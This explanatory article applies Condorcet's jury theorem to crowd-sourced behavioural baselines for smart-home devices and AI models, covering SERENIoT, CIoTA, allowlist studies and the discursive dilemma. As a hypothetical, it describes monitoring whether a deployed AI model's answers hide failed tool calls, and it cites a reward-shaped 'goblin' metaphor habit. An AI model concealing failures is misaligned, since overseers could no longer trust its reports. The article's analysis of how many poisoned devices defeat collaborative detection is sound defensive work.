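# Condorcet's jury theorem and crowd-sourced baselines for the behaviour of AI systems and devices

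## What Condorcet's jury theorem says and what a pooled baseline is

Condorcet's jury theorem, a result in probability theory, gives conditions under which the majority of a group of fallible people is more likely to be right than any single member. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published it in 1785 in a book about the votes of juries and assemblies. The voters can also be programs that watch machines, since the mathematics doesn't require them to be people. A pooled baseline is a description of normal behaviour that combines reports from many such programs, each watching its own copy of the same device or AI model.

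Several thousand homes have the same model of smart camera. Each camera sends video to its maker's servers, gets the time from another server, and checks for software updates. An owner who inspects this traffic sees a list of addresses and has little chance of telling the maker's storage provider from an intruder's server. If each home's router records which servers its camera contacts and sends the list to a common pool, the servers that appear on most of the lists can form a baseline. Each router can then block, or at least flag, any connection its camera makes to a server outside the baseline.

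One such system is *SERENIoT* (Thomasset and Barrera, 2020), a monitoring program that runs on each household's router. The program records each connection as a protocol, a remote server and a port number (which marks the type of service), then compares these records with those from the same program in other homes. Connections that a majority of the programs have recorded go on an allow list, and the router drops the rest. In a small trial with three identical smart light bulbs, the programs converged on a list containing only a time server and the manufacturer's control service.

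Pooling is useful because one laboratory's recording of a device can miss part of its normal behaviour. *Can Allowlists Capture the Variability of Home IoT Device Network Behavior?*, by He, Bryson and colleagues, gives an example involving 24 popular internet-connected household products (the "Internet of Things", or IoT). The team recorded the products' traffic in one laboratory, waited at least a week, reset the devices, and then allowed each one to reach only the internet domains it had contacted before. Six of the 24 lost some or all of their functions. Their owner and location had not changed, so the first recording had missed part of what they normally do.

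### Deployments, observers, firmware and weights

A deployment is one installed copy of a device, such as the camera in one home, or one place where an AI model is in use. An observer watches a deployment and reports what the deployment does. The program on the router is an observer, and a person or another AI model can also be one.

The theorem is about the errors of observers. If the question concerns the camera model as a whole, an observer can go wrong in two ways. It can misread a healthy camera, for instance by attaching the wrong name to a server's address. Or it can read its own camera correctly when that camera is unlike the others because someone has hacked it. In both cases, its report to the pool gives the wrong answer about the model.

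Pooling makes sense because all cameras of one model and version usually carry identical firmware, the software built into a device, so what one unit does is evidence about what the next will do. The glossary entry *firmware* from NIST, the US standards agency, describes it as programs and data stored in hardware so that they cannot change while the programs run. In the paper by He and colleagues, "product" means everything sold under one make and model name, which can include several versions, so two cameras from the same shelf may run different software.

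AI models have a close counterpart in their weights. NTIA's *Glossary*, from the US telecommunications agency, defines weights as numerical parameters that help determine a model's output in response to its inputs. Training sets these numbers. Stanford HAI's *What are Weights?* describes a trained model as essentially one particular configuration of billions of them. Every copy of a given version has the same weights.

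Suppose two hundred organisations, including a hospital, an insurer and a software firm, use the same version of the same model. In each of them the model can call other programs, and when a call fails, an observer records whether the model's answer mentions the failure or carries on as if the call had worked. If 180 of the observers report that the answer mentions the failure, that becomes the baseline for this version, and the other twenty organisations have a reason to investigate. The parallel with the camera is good but imperfect. A hospital and an insurer give the model different instructions and different work, so its behaviour can vary more between them than the behaviour of light bulbs with identical firmware. An organisation that trains its copy further ends up with new weights, so for the purposes of the pool it is running another version.

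### The theorem of 1785

Condorcet's book, the *Essai*, applies probability theory to decisions by vote. Urken, in *Grokking Condorcet’s 1785 Essai*, ranks it among the most cited and least read works in voting theory. Its mathematics is not in a modern style, and the theorem that textbooks print under Condorcet's name is a later formal statement of it. The statement below follows the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), with observers in place of jurors.

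An odd number n of observers each answer the same yes-or-no question, and the answer with more reports wins. (With an odd number there can be no tie.) Three conditions hold:

- The question has a correct answer, and that answer does not depend on the vote.
- Every observer has the same competence p, the probability that its report is correct, and p is greater than 1/2.
- The observers are independent: one observer's being right or wrong tells nothing about whether another is.

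Then the probability that the majority is correct rises as n grows, and it approaches 1 as n grows without limit.

The theorem applies only to a question whose correct answer doesn't depend on the votes, and a pooled baseline can fail this condition without anyone noticing. "Does this version of the camera contact server X in ordinary use?" meets it, because the firmware and the maker's servers determine the answer, however many homes report. "Is server X normal?" may not. If "normal" means "what most observers report", the majority is right by definition, and a theorem about the chance of its being right adds nothing. Thomasset and Barrera come close to this when they treat as legitimate a change that most homes have seen, on the ground that behaviour shared by most devices of a type is their "intended" behaviour. They also grant that the intended behaviour may itself be anomalous. Whether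 behaviour is typical, whether one camera matches the others, and whether the maker intended the behaviour are separate questions, and a majority bears on each of them differently.

A list of servers combines many yes-or-no questions, one for each server that anybody has seen, and the theorem applies to each separately. The encyclopedia entry also describes an extension by the political theorists Christian List and Robert Goodin to questions with more than two possible answers. In this version, the option with the most votes wins, and an observer's chance of choosing the correct option must exceed their chance of choosing any particular wrong one, but it need not exceed 1/2.

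Condorcet cared most about the voters' competence. According to Urken, the *Essai* repeatedly emphasizes that the enlightenment of the voters matters more than any structural feature of the vote. The modern statement also requires voters to be equally competent, because otherwise a majority can be less accurate than its best member. For example, if one observer is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time, a majority of the three is right only about 79% of the time.

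### The formula and some numbers

Under these conditions the probability of a correct majority is a sum over all the ways in which more than half of the observers can be right:

P(n) = Σ C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k), for k from (n + 1)/2 up to n.

Here k is the number of correct reports. The product p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k) is the probability that one particular set of k observers is right and all the others are wrong. Multiplying the probabilities this way is valid only if the observers are independent. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k observers from n.

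With three observers and p = 0.6, all three are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432. The sum is 0.648, so the majority is right about 65% of the time, compared with 60% for one observer. The table extends this calculation to larger groups and two other levels of competence.

| Number of observers | p = 0.4 | p = 0.51 | p = 0.6 |
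|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 51% | 60% |
| 3 | 35% | 51% | 65% |
| 11 | 25% | 53% | 75% |
| 25 | 15% | 54% | 85% |
| 101 | 2% | 58% | 98% |

1000-Word Philosophy's *Marquis de Condorcet’s Jury Theorem and Democracy* (2022) works the same example for a jury of 25 and gets 84.6%.

The right-hand column, which people usually quote, shows that the majority of a hundred or so observers is almost always right even if each observer is only a little better than a coin. The left-hand column shows the reverse. If each observer is right 40% of the time, a majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time, and larger pools are wrong even more reliably. In both cases a pool of 101 typically splits about 60 to 40, so an analyst who sees only the split cannot tell which side is right.

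At p = 0.51 (the middle column), the theorem still applies, but a majority of 101 observers is right only 58% of the time. It takes about 10,000 observers to reach the 98% that 101 observers reach at p = 0.6. Because the margin over one half is ten times smaller, the pool has to be a hundred times larger. Any p above one half is enough for the theorem, but how far above determines whether a pool of realistic size is useful.

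A baseline has many entries, so even a 98% chance of getting each one right can leave mistakes in the finished list. If observers in the camera pool have seen forty different servers, and 101 observers with p = 0.6 vote on each, the list will contain on average a little under one mistake. That may be tolerable if the filter only raises an alarm, but it is a lot if the filter cuts the connection.

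### Why the majority improves

Take an odd number n of observers and add two more. The majority's answer can change only if the first n were split as evenly as an odd number allows. If the correct side was one report short and both newcomers are right, a wrong majority becomes a right one. If the correct side was one report ahead and both newcomers are wrong, the reverse happens. Every other combination leaves the result where it was. Subtracting the second probability from the first gives the net gain from the two additions:

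P(n + 2) − P(n) = C(n, m) · [p(1 − p)]^(m + 1) · (2p − 1), where m = (n − 1)/2.

At p = 0.6, going from one observer to three adds 1 × 0.24 × 0.2 = 0.048, which raises the majority's accuracy from 0.600 to 0.648. For any p strictly between 0 and 1, the sign of the change depends only on the last factor, so each added pair raises accuracy if p is above 1/2, leaves it unchanged at 1/2 and lowers it below 1/2. The gain shrinks with each pair, so most of the benefit of a pool comes early unless p is very close to 1/2.

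The limit follows from the law of large numbers, which says that the average of many independent repetitions approaches the expected value. Independent observers who each have the same probability p of being correct are like repeated tosses of a biased coin, so the share of correct reports approaches p as the number of observers grows. If p is 0.6, the share approaches 60%, and the chance that it falls below 50% goes to zero.

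The share of correct reports varies around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), which determines how fast this happens. For 101 observers at p = 0.6, the standard deviation is about 0.05, so one half is about two standard deviations below p, and the majority is wrong about 2% of the time. If p is only 0.51, one half is a tenth as far from p, so the standard deviation must also be a tenth as large for the majority to be as reliable. That takes about a hundred times as many observers, because the standard deviation is proportional to 1/√n.

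### More reliable, but not infallible

The theorem has two conclusions. The first is that larger groups are more reliable than smaller groups or single observers. The second is that very large groups are infallible, in the sense that the chance of a wrong majority approaches zero as the group grows. In their handbook chapter *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann defend the first conclusion but reject the second, arguing that it is false in almost every real application and is not even a helpful idealisation.

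With 1,001 observers at p = 0.6, the formula puts the chance of a wrong majority below one in a billion. If a thousand routers, each wrong two times in five, were really that reliable together, security laboratories would be unnecessary. Most people who met such a figure in practice would doubt the assumptions before they believed the result. It therefore seems reasonable to treat the theorem's conclusion of infallibility as a reason to doubt its premises, as Dietrich and Spiekermann propose.

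They single out the premise of independence, which they call highly problematic even when voters do not communicate. Observers who never exchange a message can still be dependent, because a common cause (a factor that influences several reports at once) can make them right or wrong together. For example, if the programs in all the homes use the same out-of-date table to turn addresses into server names, an error in one home makes the same error more likely in every other.

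Condorcet knew that real voters do not fit the simple case. Urken's list of the questions in the fourth part of the *Essai* includes how to treat voters of unequal competence and how to allow for members of an assembly who influence one another's votes. Later work has mostly added results on which conclusions still hold when the assumptions are changed to account for such problems.

If observers differ in competence but each is better than one half by at least some fixed margin, the majority's reliability still approaches certainty as the group grows, but it may not improve steadily, as in the example of the one good observer and the two mediocre ones. Dietrich and Spiekermann remark that this keeps the wrong one of the jury theorem's two conclusions. Their own theorem keeps steady improvement instead. They hold all the common causes fixed, so that the remaining errors are independent, and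 they allow observers to be worse than chance on some questions, provided that they are more often better than chance than worse across the whole range. Reliability then rises with group size but generally stays below certainty, with a limit that depends on how often the shared evidence points to the right answer.

A pooled camera baseline has a real advantage over a jury, because each added home supplies a new measurement, while an added juror only interprets the same evidence again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar case, in which doctors each run a separate test for a virus on the same patient, and allows that this is perhaps the only kind of setting in which infallibility could be defended. But the defence requires that the tests share no cause of error, and something in the patient's body may affect all of them. Homes in a camera pool may likewise run the same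 monitoring program on the same model of router, and a fault in that program would distort every report in the same way.

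## Choosing which claim about normal behaviour to test

The theorem applies only to questions whose correct answer doesn't depend on the votes. "Is this normal?" is such a question only once someone has decided what "normal" means. Suppose a version of the smart camera sends a short message every night to server X, which belongs to a company that analyses customer data. Two owners could agree on all these facts and still disagree about whether the behaviour is normal.

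The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same trouble in politics. If nobody has settled whether a presidential election asks who would best promote the public good or who would best satisfy the citizens' preferences, it is unclear which votes are correct. Jury theorems can still apply, but only once someone has picked the question. A pooled baseline offers three to pick from:

- The typical-behaviour claim is that this version usually behaves in a stated way. Most cameras of the version contact server X at night, or in most organisations the AI model's answer mentions a failed call to another program.
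- The matching claim is that one deployment behaves like the others of its version. The camera in this home contacts the servers that most of the others contact, or the hospital's copy of the model treats failed calls as most other copies do.
- The intended-behaviour claim is that what the deployments have in common is what the system is supposed to do. The maker meant the camera to contact server X, or the developer meant the model to mention failed calls.

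### Typical behaviour

Whether the typical-behaviour claim is true depends on the share of all installed cameras of this version that contact server X on an ordinary night. The cameras send their messages whether or not a router is recording, so this share exists before anybody reports. For the AI model, the claim has to include a rate, because the same copy may mention one failed call and not the next. "In most organisations, the model mentions at least nine in ten failed calls" is definite enough to be true or false, unlike "The model is honest about failures".

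What counts as a vote is less obvious, because each router sees only its own camera. Its vote is about whether that camera contacts server X, and the right answer may be yes in one home and no in the next, whereas Condorcet's jurors all face the same question. The encyclopedia entry describes a separate family of jury theorems for voters who each track a fact about themselves, where the collectively correct answer is defined as the one that is correct for most of them. According to the entry, this answer can change as voters join. A pool can avoid the problem by fixing the population in advance, for example as all cameras of the version in use on a given date.

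Let q be the share of cameras that contact server X, and p the probability that a router reports correctly on its own camera. If the reporting homes are a random sample, the probability that a report is a yes is

qp + (1 − q)(1 − p) = 1/2 + (2q − 1)(2p − 1)/2.

The two margins over one half multiply, and the product can be very small. If 60% of cameras contact the server and each router is right 60% of the time, only 52% of reports will be yes. A router that is right about its own camera 60% of the time is right about the version only 52% of the time. The margin falls from 10 percentage points to 2, so the pool needs about 25 times as many homes to be equally reliable.

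The formula assumes that routers are equally good at recognising a contact and the absence of one. Schamberger (2021), in *The metaethical dilemma of epistemic democracy*, notes the corresponding condition for voters who judge their own interests, which is that people best served by option A must be about as likely to realise it as people best served by option B. Routers could easily fail to meet this condition. Suppose again that 60% of cameras contact server X, but the message is so brief that a router detects it in only 80% of those homes, while no router ever reports a contact that didn't happen. Then only 48% of reports are yes, so the majority gets the version wrong, and adding homes makes that error more likely.

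### Defining "normal" as what most deployments do

It is tempting to skip all this and define normal behaviour as whatever most deployments do. A complete and accurate count then settles every question. If there are 10,000 cameras of the version and 9,000 of them contact server X, contacting it is normal by definition. The theorem then matters only for errors in observing, such as the brief message that a router misses. (A pool that covers only some homes also has sampling error, as any survey does.)

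Schamberger points out a drawback of this kind of definition in a debate about democracy. Some defenders of majority rule suggest that a political decision is correct if it is correct from the majority's point of view. Schamberger grants that this standard is objective, since there is a fact about what the majority approves. But someone who accepts it can object to a decision only by showing that it departs from the majority's view, not by criticising the view itself. Similarly, owners who define "normal" as what most devices do can complain only that somebody miscounted or that the list is out of date. If most cameras send data to a company that has no business with it, these owners have to call that normal and object to it on other grounds.

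### Matching the other deployments

The matching claim depends on what this camera does and what most cameras of its version do. Both are facts regardless of what anyone reports. The other homes' reports are evidence only about what most cameras do. The household relies on its own router to observe its own camera, and reports from a thousand other homes can't make that router more accurate.

Suppose the pool is right about server X with probability 0.98, the home router reads its own camera correctly with probability 0.6, and the two errors are independent. The verdict "matches" or "differs" is then correct with probability 0.98 × 0.6 + 0.02 × 0.4, or about 0.60. The second term covers the case where both are wrong, since two errors on a yes-or-no question cancel out. Watching the same camera for more nights could raise this figure, but adding homes to the pool would barely change it.

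The choice of comparison group also must not depend on the behaviour under test. In *SERENIoT*, Thomasset and Barrera's program does use that behaviour. It groups devices by the connections they make in a short period after installation and assumes that devices with identical sets of connections are of the same type. Thomasset and Barrera acknowledge that a device infected before installation can end up in a group of similarly infected devices, which it would match perfectly. Grouping devices by model and firmware version avoids this problem.

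A mismatch is also not necessarily a fault. An owner who backs up video to a private server creates a connection that no other home has, and Thomasset and Barrera concede that their system would block it. Some of the twenty organisations in which the AI model does not mention failed calls may have told it to keep technical details out of its answers.

### Intended behaviour

The maker intended the nightly message if the people responsible for the design decided that the camera should send it, but not if the message comes from a test setting that someone forgot to remove. Whether they made that decision was settled before any report, so the intended-behaviour claim also meets the theorem's condition. However, a router cannot observe a design decision. Its report of a connection counts as a vote about intention only if we assume that cameras do what their makers intended.

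When that premise is false, accurate observation leads to wrong votes. If nobody intended the message to server X, a router that detects the message 95% of the time votes correctly about the intention only 5% of the time. By the formula for the majority, the majority vote of a large pool of such routers is almost certain to be wrong.

A device's normal network behaviour is also hard to look up. Manufacturers typically do not document it, according to *Intelligent Detection of Non-Essential IoT Traffic on the Home Gateway* (2025), even though a standard format for such descriptions exists.

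"Intended" also leaves open whose intention counts. In *Blocking without Breaking*, Mandalari, Dubois and colleagues (2021) tested 31 home devices by using a main function of each, such as a camera's live stream, while blocking, one at a time, the servers the device contacted. Sixteen devices contacted at least one server that the function did not need, and one contacted eleven such servers. The team could block every server that belonged to an outside company without breaking the function. The makers may well have wanted some of these connections, for advertising or statistics, but the test detected no benefit to the owners. So "the maker intended it", "the function needs it" and "the owner wants it" are different claims, and a baseline of common connections doesn't distinguish them.

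Each automated test run can count as a vote on whether a device needs a server, but not on whether the contact is intended. Because devices sometimes fail for unrelated reasons, Mandalari and colleagues ran each test at least ten times and accepted a result only when at least 80% of the runs agreed. They calculate that if a single run is wrong at most 20% of the time, the chance of accepting a wrong result is below 0.0078%. Condorcet's reasoning suits this kind of question because it has a correct yes-or-no answer, such as whether a camera can stream without a particular server. However, the calculation assumes that the runs fail independently, and a script that always misreads the same screen would give the wrong result in every run.

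AI models can share unintended behaviour too. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced the habit to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which had unintentionally given high rewards to creature metaphors. It also found that the habit had spread to answers given without that personality. Observers in many organisations could have reported the rise accurately, and their agreement would have supported a typical-behaviour claim about the rate, but OpenAI had to examine the training to find out that the rise was unintended.

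### From the majority to the maker's intention

Thomasset and Barrera have some reason to infer intention from what most devices do. If 900 of 1,000 cameras contact server X, the cause is probably something common to the whole version, rather than one owner's settings, a single defective unit or a break-in at one house. Most of what a whole version does is presumably deliberate. But counting more devices can strengthen this inference only up to a point. Suppose that makers intend nine in ten of the behaviours that all units of a version share. Then counting every camera in the world would still leave a one-in-ten chance that contacting server X is an accident. Adding more homes cannot reduce that chance, because they all have the same software.

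Thomasset and Barrera cite an incident from January 2020 as an example of intended behaviour that is itself anomalous. Android Police (2020) reported that the owner of a Xiaomi camera tried to view its feed on a Google Nest Hub, a smart display, and instead received still pictures from strangers' homes, including one of a sleeping baby. Xiaomi blamed an update of 26 December 2019 meant to improve streaming quality. It said that 1,044 users had connected this camera to a Google display, and that the fault could have affected only the few with very poor network connections.

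The Xiaomi camera fault is an odd example because, by Xiaomi's account, it was unintended and so rare that most cameras never showed it. A pooled baseline would probably have missed it also because *SERENIoT* does not record the contents of a connection. If the strangers' pictures arrived over the usual connection, as seems likely, every router would have recorded ordinary traffic. A person looking at a screen discovered the fault. The unneeded connections that Mandalari and colleagues found better illustrate how a baseline can include behaviour that owners have reason to object to.

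Thomasset and Barrera reply that such cases are better handled by distrusting the device itself and taking action against the manufacturer. This division of labour is reasonable, because a filter in a home router is meant to stop intruders and can't change what a company builds into its products. Google also acted quickly in the Xiaomi case, cutting off all Xiaomi devices from its displays and voice assistant within about a day. The measure was blunt. Google judged that the fault was limited to Xiaomi's camera technology and acknowledged a significant impact on users of Xiaomi devices, in a statement reproduced in Sophos' *Google suspends Xiaomi from Home Hub over camera privacy glitch*. The cameras regained their connection only in mid-January.

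The reply works less well for quieter faults, because somebody has to know that there is a reason to act. Nobody needs a specification to see that a camera shouldn't show a stranger's baby. But most routers would record a nightly message to server X, the system would put it on the allow list, and the maker could say it was deliberate. A pool's records would still show a regulator how widespread the message is, but that supports only a claim about typical behaviour, and the case against the maker would have to come from elsewhere. In effect, the reply no longer relies on inferring intention from majority behaviour, so it would be clearer to call the allow list a list of typical connections.

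### A baseline that no deployment shows

Even the typical-behaviour claim can go wrong when a baseline has several entries. Suppose that every router reports accurately and that the cameras of one version fall into three equal groups, perhaps because the maker has three storage servers and assigns two of them to each camera.

| Group | Server A | Server B | Server C | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
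| One third of cameras | yes | yes | no | no |
| One third of cameras | yes | no | yes | no |
| One third of cameras | no | yes | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

Servers A, B and C each get votes from two-thirds of the cameras, so voting on each server separately puts all three in the baseline, even though no camera contacts all three.

This is a case of the discursive dilemma, a problem in judgement aggregation, which is the study of how groups combine yes-or-no judgements on connected questions. List and Pettit (2002) give an example with the same pattern in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*. Three employees are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree that they should do so only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these conditions and accepts the other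 two. Every condition therefore wins by two votes to one, yet all three employees oppose giving up the pay rise.

If the group follows the majority on every question, it contradicts itself, so to stay consistent it must overrule the majority on at least one. List and Pettit prove that this problem extends beyond majority voting. No procedure that treats all members alike and all propositions alike can guarantee complete and consistent group judgements from every possible combination of consistent individual judgements.

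The employees disagree about a single danger and a single device, so some of them must be mistaken. But the routers' reports can all be accurate because they cover different cameras, so more accurate observers would not remove the problem.

How much harm pooling does depends on how the baseline is used. If A, B and C form an allow list, every camera can work, but each is also permitted to contact a server that it never uses. If a healthy camera must contact every server on the list, every camera in the pool fails. Suppose that after a failed call the AI model mentions the failure and tries again in a third of the organisations, mentions the failure and asks the user what to do in another third, and tries again and asks the user in the rest. A pooled description would include all three behaviours, although the model shows only two of them in any one organisation.

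A stricter threshold can still produce a list of servers that no camera contacts in full. If cameras fall into ten equal groups, and each group skips a different one of ten servers, every server has 90% support but no camera contacts all ten. In general, if each of k entries has support s, the share of deployments that show every entry is at least 1 − k(1 − s), and can be exactly that low. For a list of forty servers, each would need more than 98.75% support to guarantee that most cameras contact all of them.

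This has happened in real votes. *The paradox of multiple elections* (Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour, 1998) describes a 1990 California ballot with 28 propositions, on which none of the 1.8 million Los Angeles County voters in the data was on the winning side every time. This is plausible because, if voters sided with the majority 60% of the time on each proposition independently, only about one in 1.8 million would be expected to do so on all 28. Cameras with identical firmware should agree far more than voters do, so the danger is modest for a simple device, but it is greater for an AI model whose work and instructions differ between organisations.

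Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker discuss letting people vote for whole combinations, and a pool can do something similar by keeping each deployment's full list together. In the three-server example, the pool would then show three combinations, each shared by a third of the cameras. None has a majority, so the accurate claim about typical behaviour is that this version has three common configurations. A household can check its camera against each of them.

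| Claim | What makes it true | What a majority can contribute in principle |
|---|---|---|
| Typical behaviour | The share of deployments that show the behaviour | Direct evidence, by outvoting errors in observing; for a combination of behaviours, only if the pool counts combinations |
| Matching | What this deployment does, compared with what most others do | The standard of comparison, but not a more accurate reading of this deployment |
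| Intended behaviour | What the people responsible decided the system should do | Evidence against purely local causes, but none that separates a design decision from an accident shared by every copy |

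## Collecting and counting reports from many deployments

To find out whether most smart cameras of one version contact server X, something has to record what each camera does in a format that matches the records from other homes. Someone also has to decide which cameras to count together and how many positive reports are enough. Researchers have built at least two systems that do all of this for home devices, and their choices affect what the final majority means.

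### Voting on what happens inside a program

In *CIoTA* (Golomb, Mirsky and Elovici, 2018), a small monitoring program called an agent runs on each smart light or camera. It watches one of the device's other programs, such as the web server the owner uses to change the settings.

A running program jumps from place to place in memory whenever it calls a function or repeats a loop. The agent divides the program's memory into regions and counts the jumps from each region to every other. If 150 of the program's 200 jumps out of region 12 went to region 13, the agent estimates the probability of that jump as 150/200 = 0.75. The resulting table of probabilities is a Markov chain, a model in which the next step depends only on the current state. Code inserted by an intruder makes the program jump to places it rarely or never visits, which lowers the average probability of recent jumps. The agent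 raises an alarm when that average falls below a set level.

Agents on identical devices combine their models in blocks. For example, a smart bulb starts a block with its own model and passes the block to neighbouring bulbs, which add theirs. When the block is full, every bulb merges the models in it and replaces its own with the result.

The vote happens in the merging step. For each jump, the agent counts how many models in the block have recorded it at least once. If their share exceeds a consensus threshold, the agent keeps the jump and adds up the counts from all the models. Otherwise it sets the count to zero. In a block of 20 with a threshold of 75%, the agent keeps a jump that 18 devices have recorded and removes one that only three have recorded, even if it was rare and harmless. Each device has one vote on whether a jump belongs in the model, but busy devices have more influence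 on its probability because the merge adds raw counts. A "no" vote means only that the device has not made the jump yet.

Before a device joins a block, its agent merges the models collected so far and compares the result with its own model. The agent adds its model only if the average difference between the probabilities is below a cutoff, so a block can fill up only if one device after another passes this check.

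*Lightweight Collaborative Anomaly Detection for the IoT using Blockchain* (Mirsky, Golomb and Elovici, 2020) keeps this design and tests it more fully. It also explains how to make the models comparable. Many operating systems load the same program at different places in memory on different devices to make intrusion harder. An agent therefore has to describe each region by its position within a software library, because otherwise the same jump would look different on two devices.

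### Tests on 48 small computers

In a 2018 test, Golomb and colleagues set up 48 Raspberry Pis (cheap single-board computers) to act as smart cameras and lights. After about an hour of normal operation, the researchers attacked one device with code that tried to contact its controller once a minute. A model merged from 20 devices clearly detected the attack without false alarms.

Mirsky and colleagues used 48 Raspberry Pis again and added a program from a Wi-Fi router. They kept the devices busy with manual use, random inputs and recorded data such as video. They then measured how often models with different amounts of training flagged normal behaviour as suspicious:

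| Training time per device | Number of devices | Smart light | Smart camera | Router |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 5 | 36.4% | 33.1% | 14.0% |
| 1 minute | 10 | 32.1% | 32.7% | 13.7% |
| 1 minute | 20 | 24.9% | 32.3% | 8.1% |
| 1 minute | 30 | 22.9% | 27.3% | 2.4% |
| 1 minute | 48 | 20.0% | 25.5% | 2.1% |
| 48 minutes | 1 | 20.0% | 32.3% | 2.2% |
| 48 minutes | 48 | 0.03% | 0.12% | 0.00% |
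| 120 minutes | 48 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

(Two of the camera figures, for 48 devices at one minute and for the single device, lack a decimal point in the original. The values here are the only readings that make sense as rates.)

More devices meant fewer false alarms, mostly because they supplied more minutes of recording, which is a different benefit from the one in Condorcet's theorem. One minute on each of 48 lights gave the same false-alarm rate as 48 minutes on a single light, and the two rates for the router were almost equal. Only the camera did noticeably better with 48 devices than with one device for the same total time, perhaps because the 48 devices were exposed to more varied conditions. The table also doesn't separate the effect of adding records together from the effect of voting on them.

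The vote matters more when some devices are already infected. For malicious activity that looks normal enough to pass each device's own check, Mirsky and colleagues found that an attacker had to poison 15 of the 20 models in a block before the merged model failed to detect the attack.

However, this result is for a threshold of 75%, while the same paper lists 25% as the default for its experiments. Golomb and colleagues used 75% in 2018, so the infection test may have kept the threshold from that earlier design. The merging rule as printed keeps a jump only if more than the threshold share of models recorded it, so a malicious jump would need to be in 16 of the 20 models at 75%, but in only six at 25%. The false-alarm table presumably reflects the 25% setting, so it would be a mistake to combine it with the resistance to 15 poisoned models. The 2018 test had no false alarms at 75%, but it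 reported much less detail.

The difference between six and 15 is large in practice. Suppose an attacker controls half of a very large pool and each block of 20 is a random draw from it. A block then contains at least 15 infected devices about 2% of the time, but at least six about 98% of the time. Mirsky and colleagues expect real blocks to hold 10,000 to 100,000 models, which would remove most of this random variation. The share of infected devices in a block would then be close to their share in the pool, so the attacker would need to control roughly the threshold share of all devices.

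The devices' own check may also be weaker than it looks. The formula in the 2020 paper adds up the differences between two models' probabilities and divides by the square of the number of regions. The probabilities of leaving any one region sum to 1, so two models can differ by at most 2 per region, and the result can't exceed 2 divided by the number of regions. With the team's cutoff of 0.05, any two models of a program with more than 40 regions would pass as similar. At 256 bytes per region, 40 regions is only about 10 kilobytes. The team's software may scale the distance differently, since Mirsky and colleagues say that healthy devices would reject a poisoned block. If it follows the printed formula, the vote on each jump provides nearly all the protection.

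### Voting on connections

*SERENIoT*, the system by Thomasset and Barrera, observes the device from the router, so the device's software doesn't have to change. It hashes each connection's protocol, remote server and port number into a signature, a short code that is always the same for the same input. Connections in two homes count as the same only if all three match.

The program identifies the server by its domain name if it can find one and by its numerical address if it can't. This can change the result of a vote, because a large service often has many addresses under one name. In the trial with three light bulbs, the program recorded the maker's control service under a bare address. If the bulbs had connected to three different machines of that service, their votes would have been split among three entries.

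A new device first goes through a profiling phase, which took about a minute for most of the devices tested. During this phase the router lets all traffic through and collects the signatures. It then sorts the signatures and hashes the list, and the hash determines which allow list the device joins. Thomasset and Barrera chose not to group devices by hardware address, because a manufacturer can have several address ranges and malicious software may be able to change a device's address.

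The routers count the votes without a central authority by keeping the allow lists in a blockchain, a shared record that grows in linked blocks. They compete to solve a computational puzzle, and the winner adds the next block, which contains the new signatures it has detected. Other routers build on that block only if they have detected all its signatures themselves, and every router adopts the longest chain. Signatures that most routers have detected therefore end up in the chain that grows fastest. This amounts to one vote per router only if the routers have similar computing power, because a faster machine wins more often.

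The blockchain lets the system run without a central authority, but it takes a lot of storage. Thomasset and Barrera estimate that with 10,000 types of device, the part that every router must store would grow by about 511 gigabytes a year. They plan to let old blocks expire. A central server could count the same votes with much less storage, but households would have to trust whoever ran it.

In the trial with real devices, the team connected one LIFX bulb to each of three Raspberry Pis and controlled the bulbs through the manufacturer's app. The filter caused no noticeable delay, but the bulbs were identical and needed only two kinds of connection, so there was almost nothing to decide by vote.

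The simulations were much larger, running 20 to 1,000 routers as separate programs on rented Amazon servers. The simulated routers replayed nine days of recorded traffic from 53 devices, in random order and at random intervals. For simple devices, the routers converged on allow lists and blocked suspicious connections that the team had injected into a few of them. A new signature usually entered the allow list once about 51% of the routers had recorded it.

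That figure shows the race between chains behaves like a majority vote. It is weaker evidence about whether a thousand real households would agree, because all the simulated homes with a given camera replayed traffic from the same recording. They could differ in timing but not in settings, location or use. Replaying one recording on a thousand routers tests the counting method well but provides only one observation of the camera.

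The simulated routers reached no consensus on a list for iPads, iPhones and Android tablets, even though they replayed the same recordings. The owner's choices determine most of what such a device connects to, and Thomasset and Barrera designed their system for simpler products. They estimate that such products make up about 41% of the connected devices in North American homes and 28% in Western Europe.

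The grouping method probably adds to the difficulty, because it puts devices in the same group only if they produce exactly the same set of signatures during profiling. Suppose a device makes ten kinds of connection, and each has an independent 90% chance of occurring in the first minute. The chance that all ten occur is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Nearly two-thirds of healthy, identical devices would therefore miss at least one kind of connection and join smaller groups.

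### A separate pool for compromised devices

Because *SERENIoT* groups devices by behaviour, cameras infected before installation can end up in a group of their own. Suppose 50 of 1,000 identical cameras are infected this way, contact the attacker's server within the first minute, and are grouped together. All the reports in their group include that server, so the routers let the traffic through. If all 1,000 cameras were in one group, only 5% of the reports would include the server, and the routers would block it.

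But the same rule protects the healthy cameras. If 600 of the 1,000 cameras were infected, a single pool for the whole version would add the attacker's server to every camera's allow list. With separate groups, the 400 healthy cameras keep a clean list. Grouping by behaviour does not protect devices that are infected early, but it prevents them from outvoting the rest.

The outcome is better if the infection stays quiet during profiling. The camera joins the healthy group, and when it later tries to reach the attacker's server, the routers block it unless most of the group also tries to reach that server. A pool operator could also look for small groups whose signatures match a large group's except for one extra server. The cameras in such a group might be infected or have an unusual setting, so somebody would have to inspect one.

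### Collecting without voting

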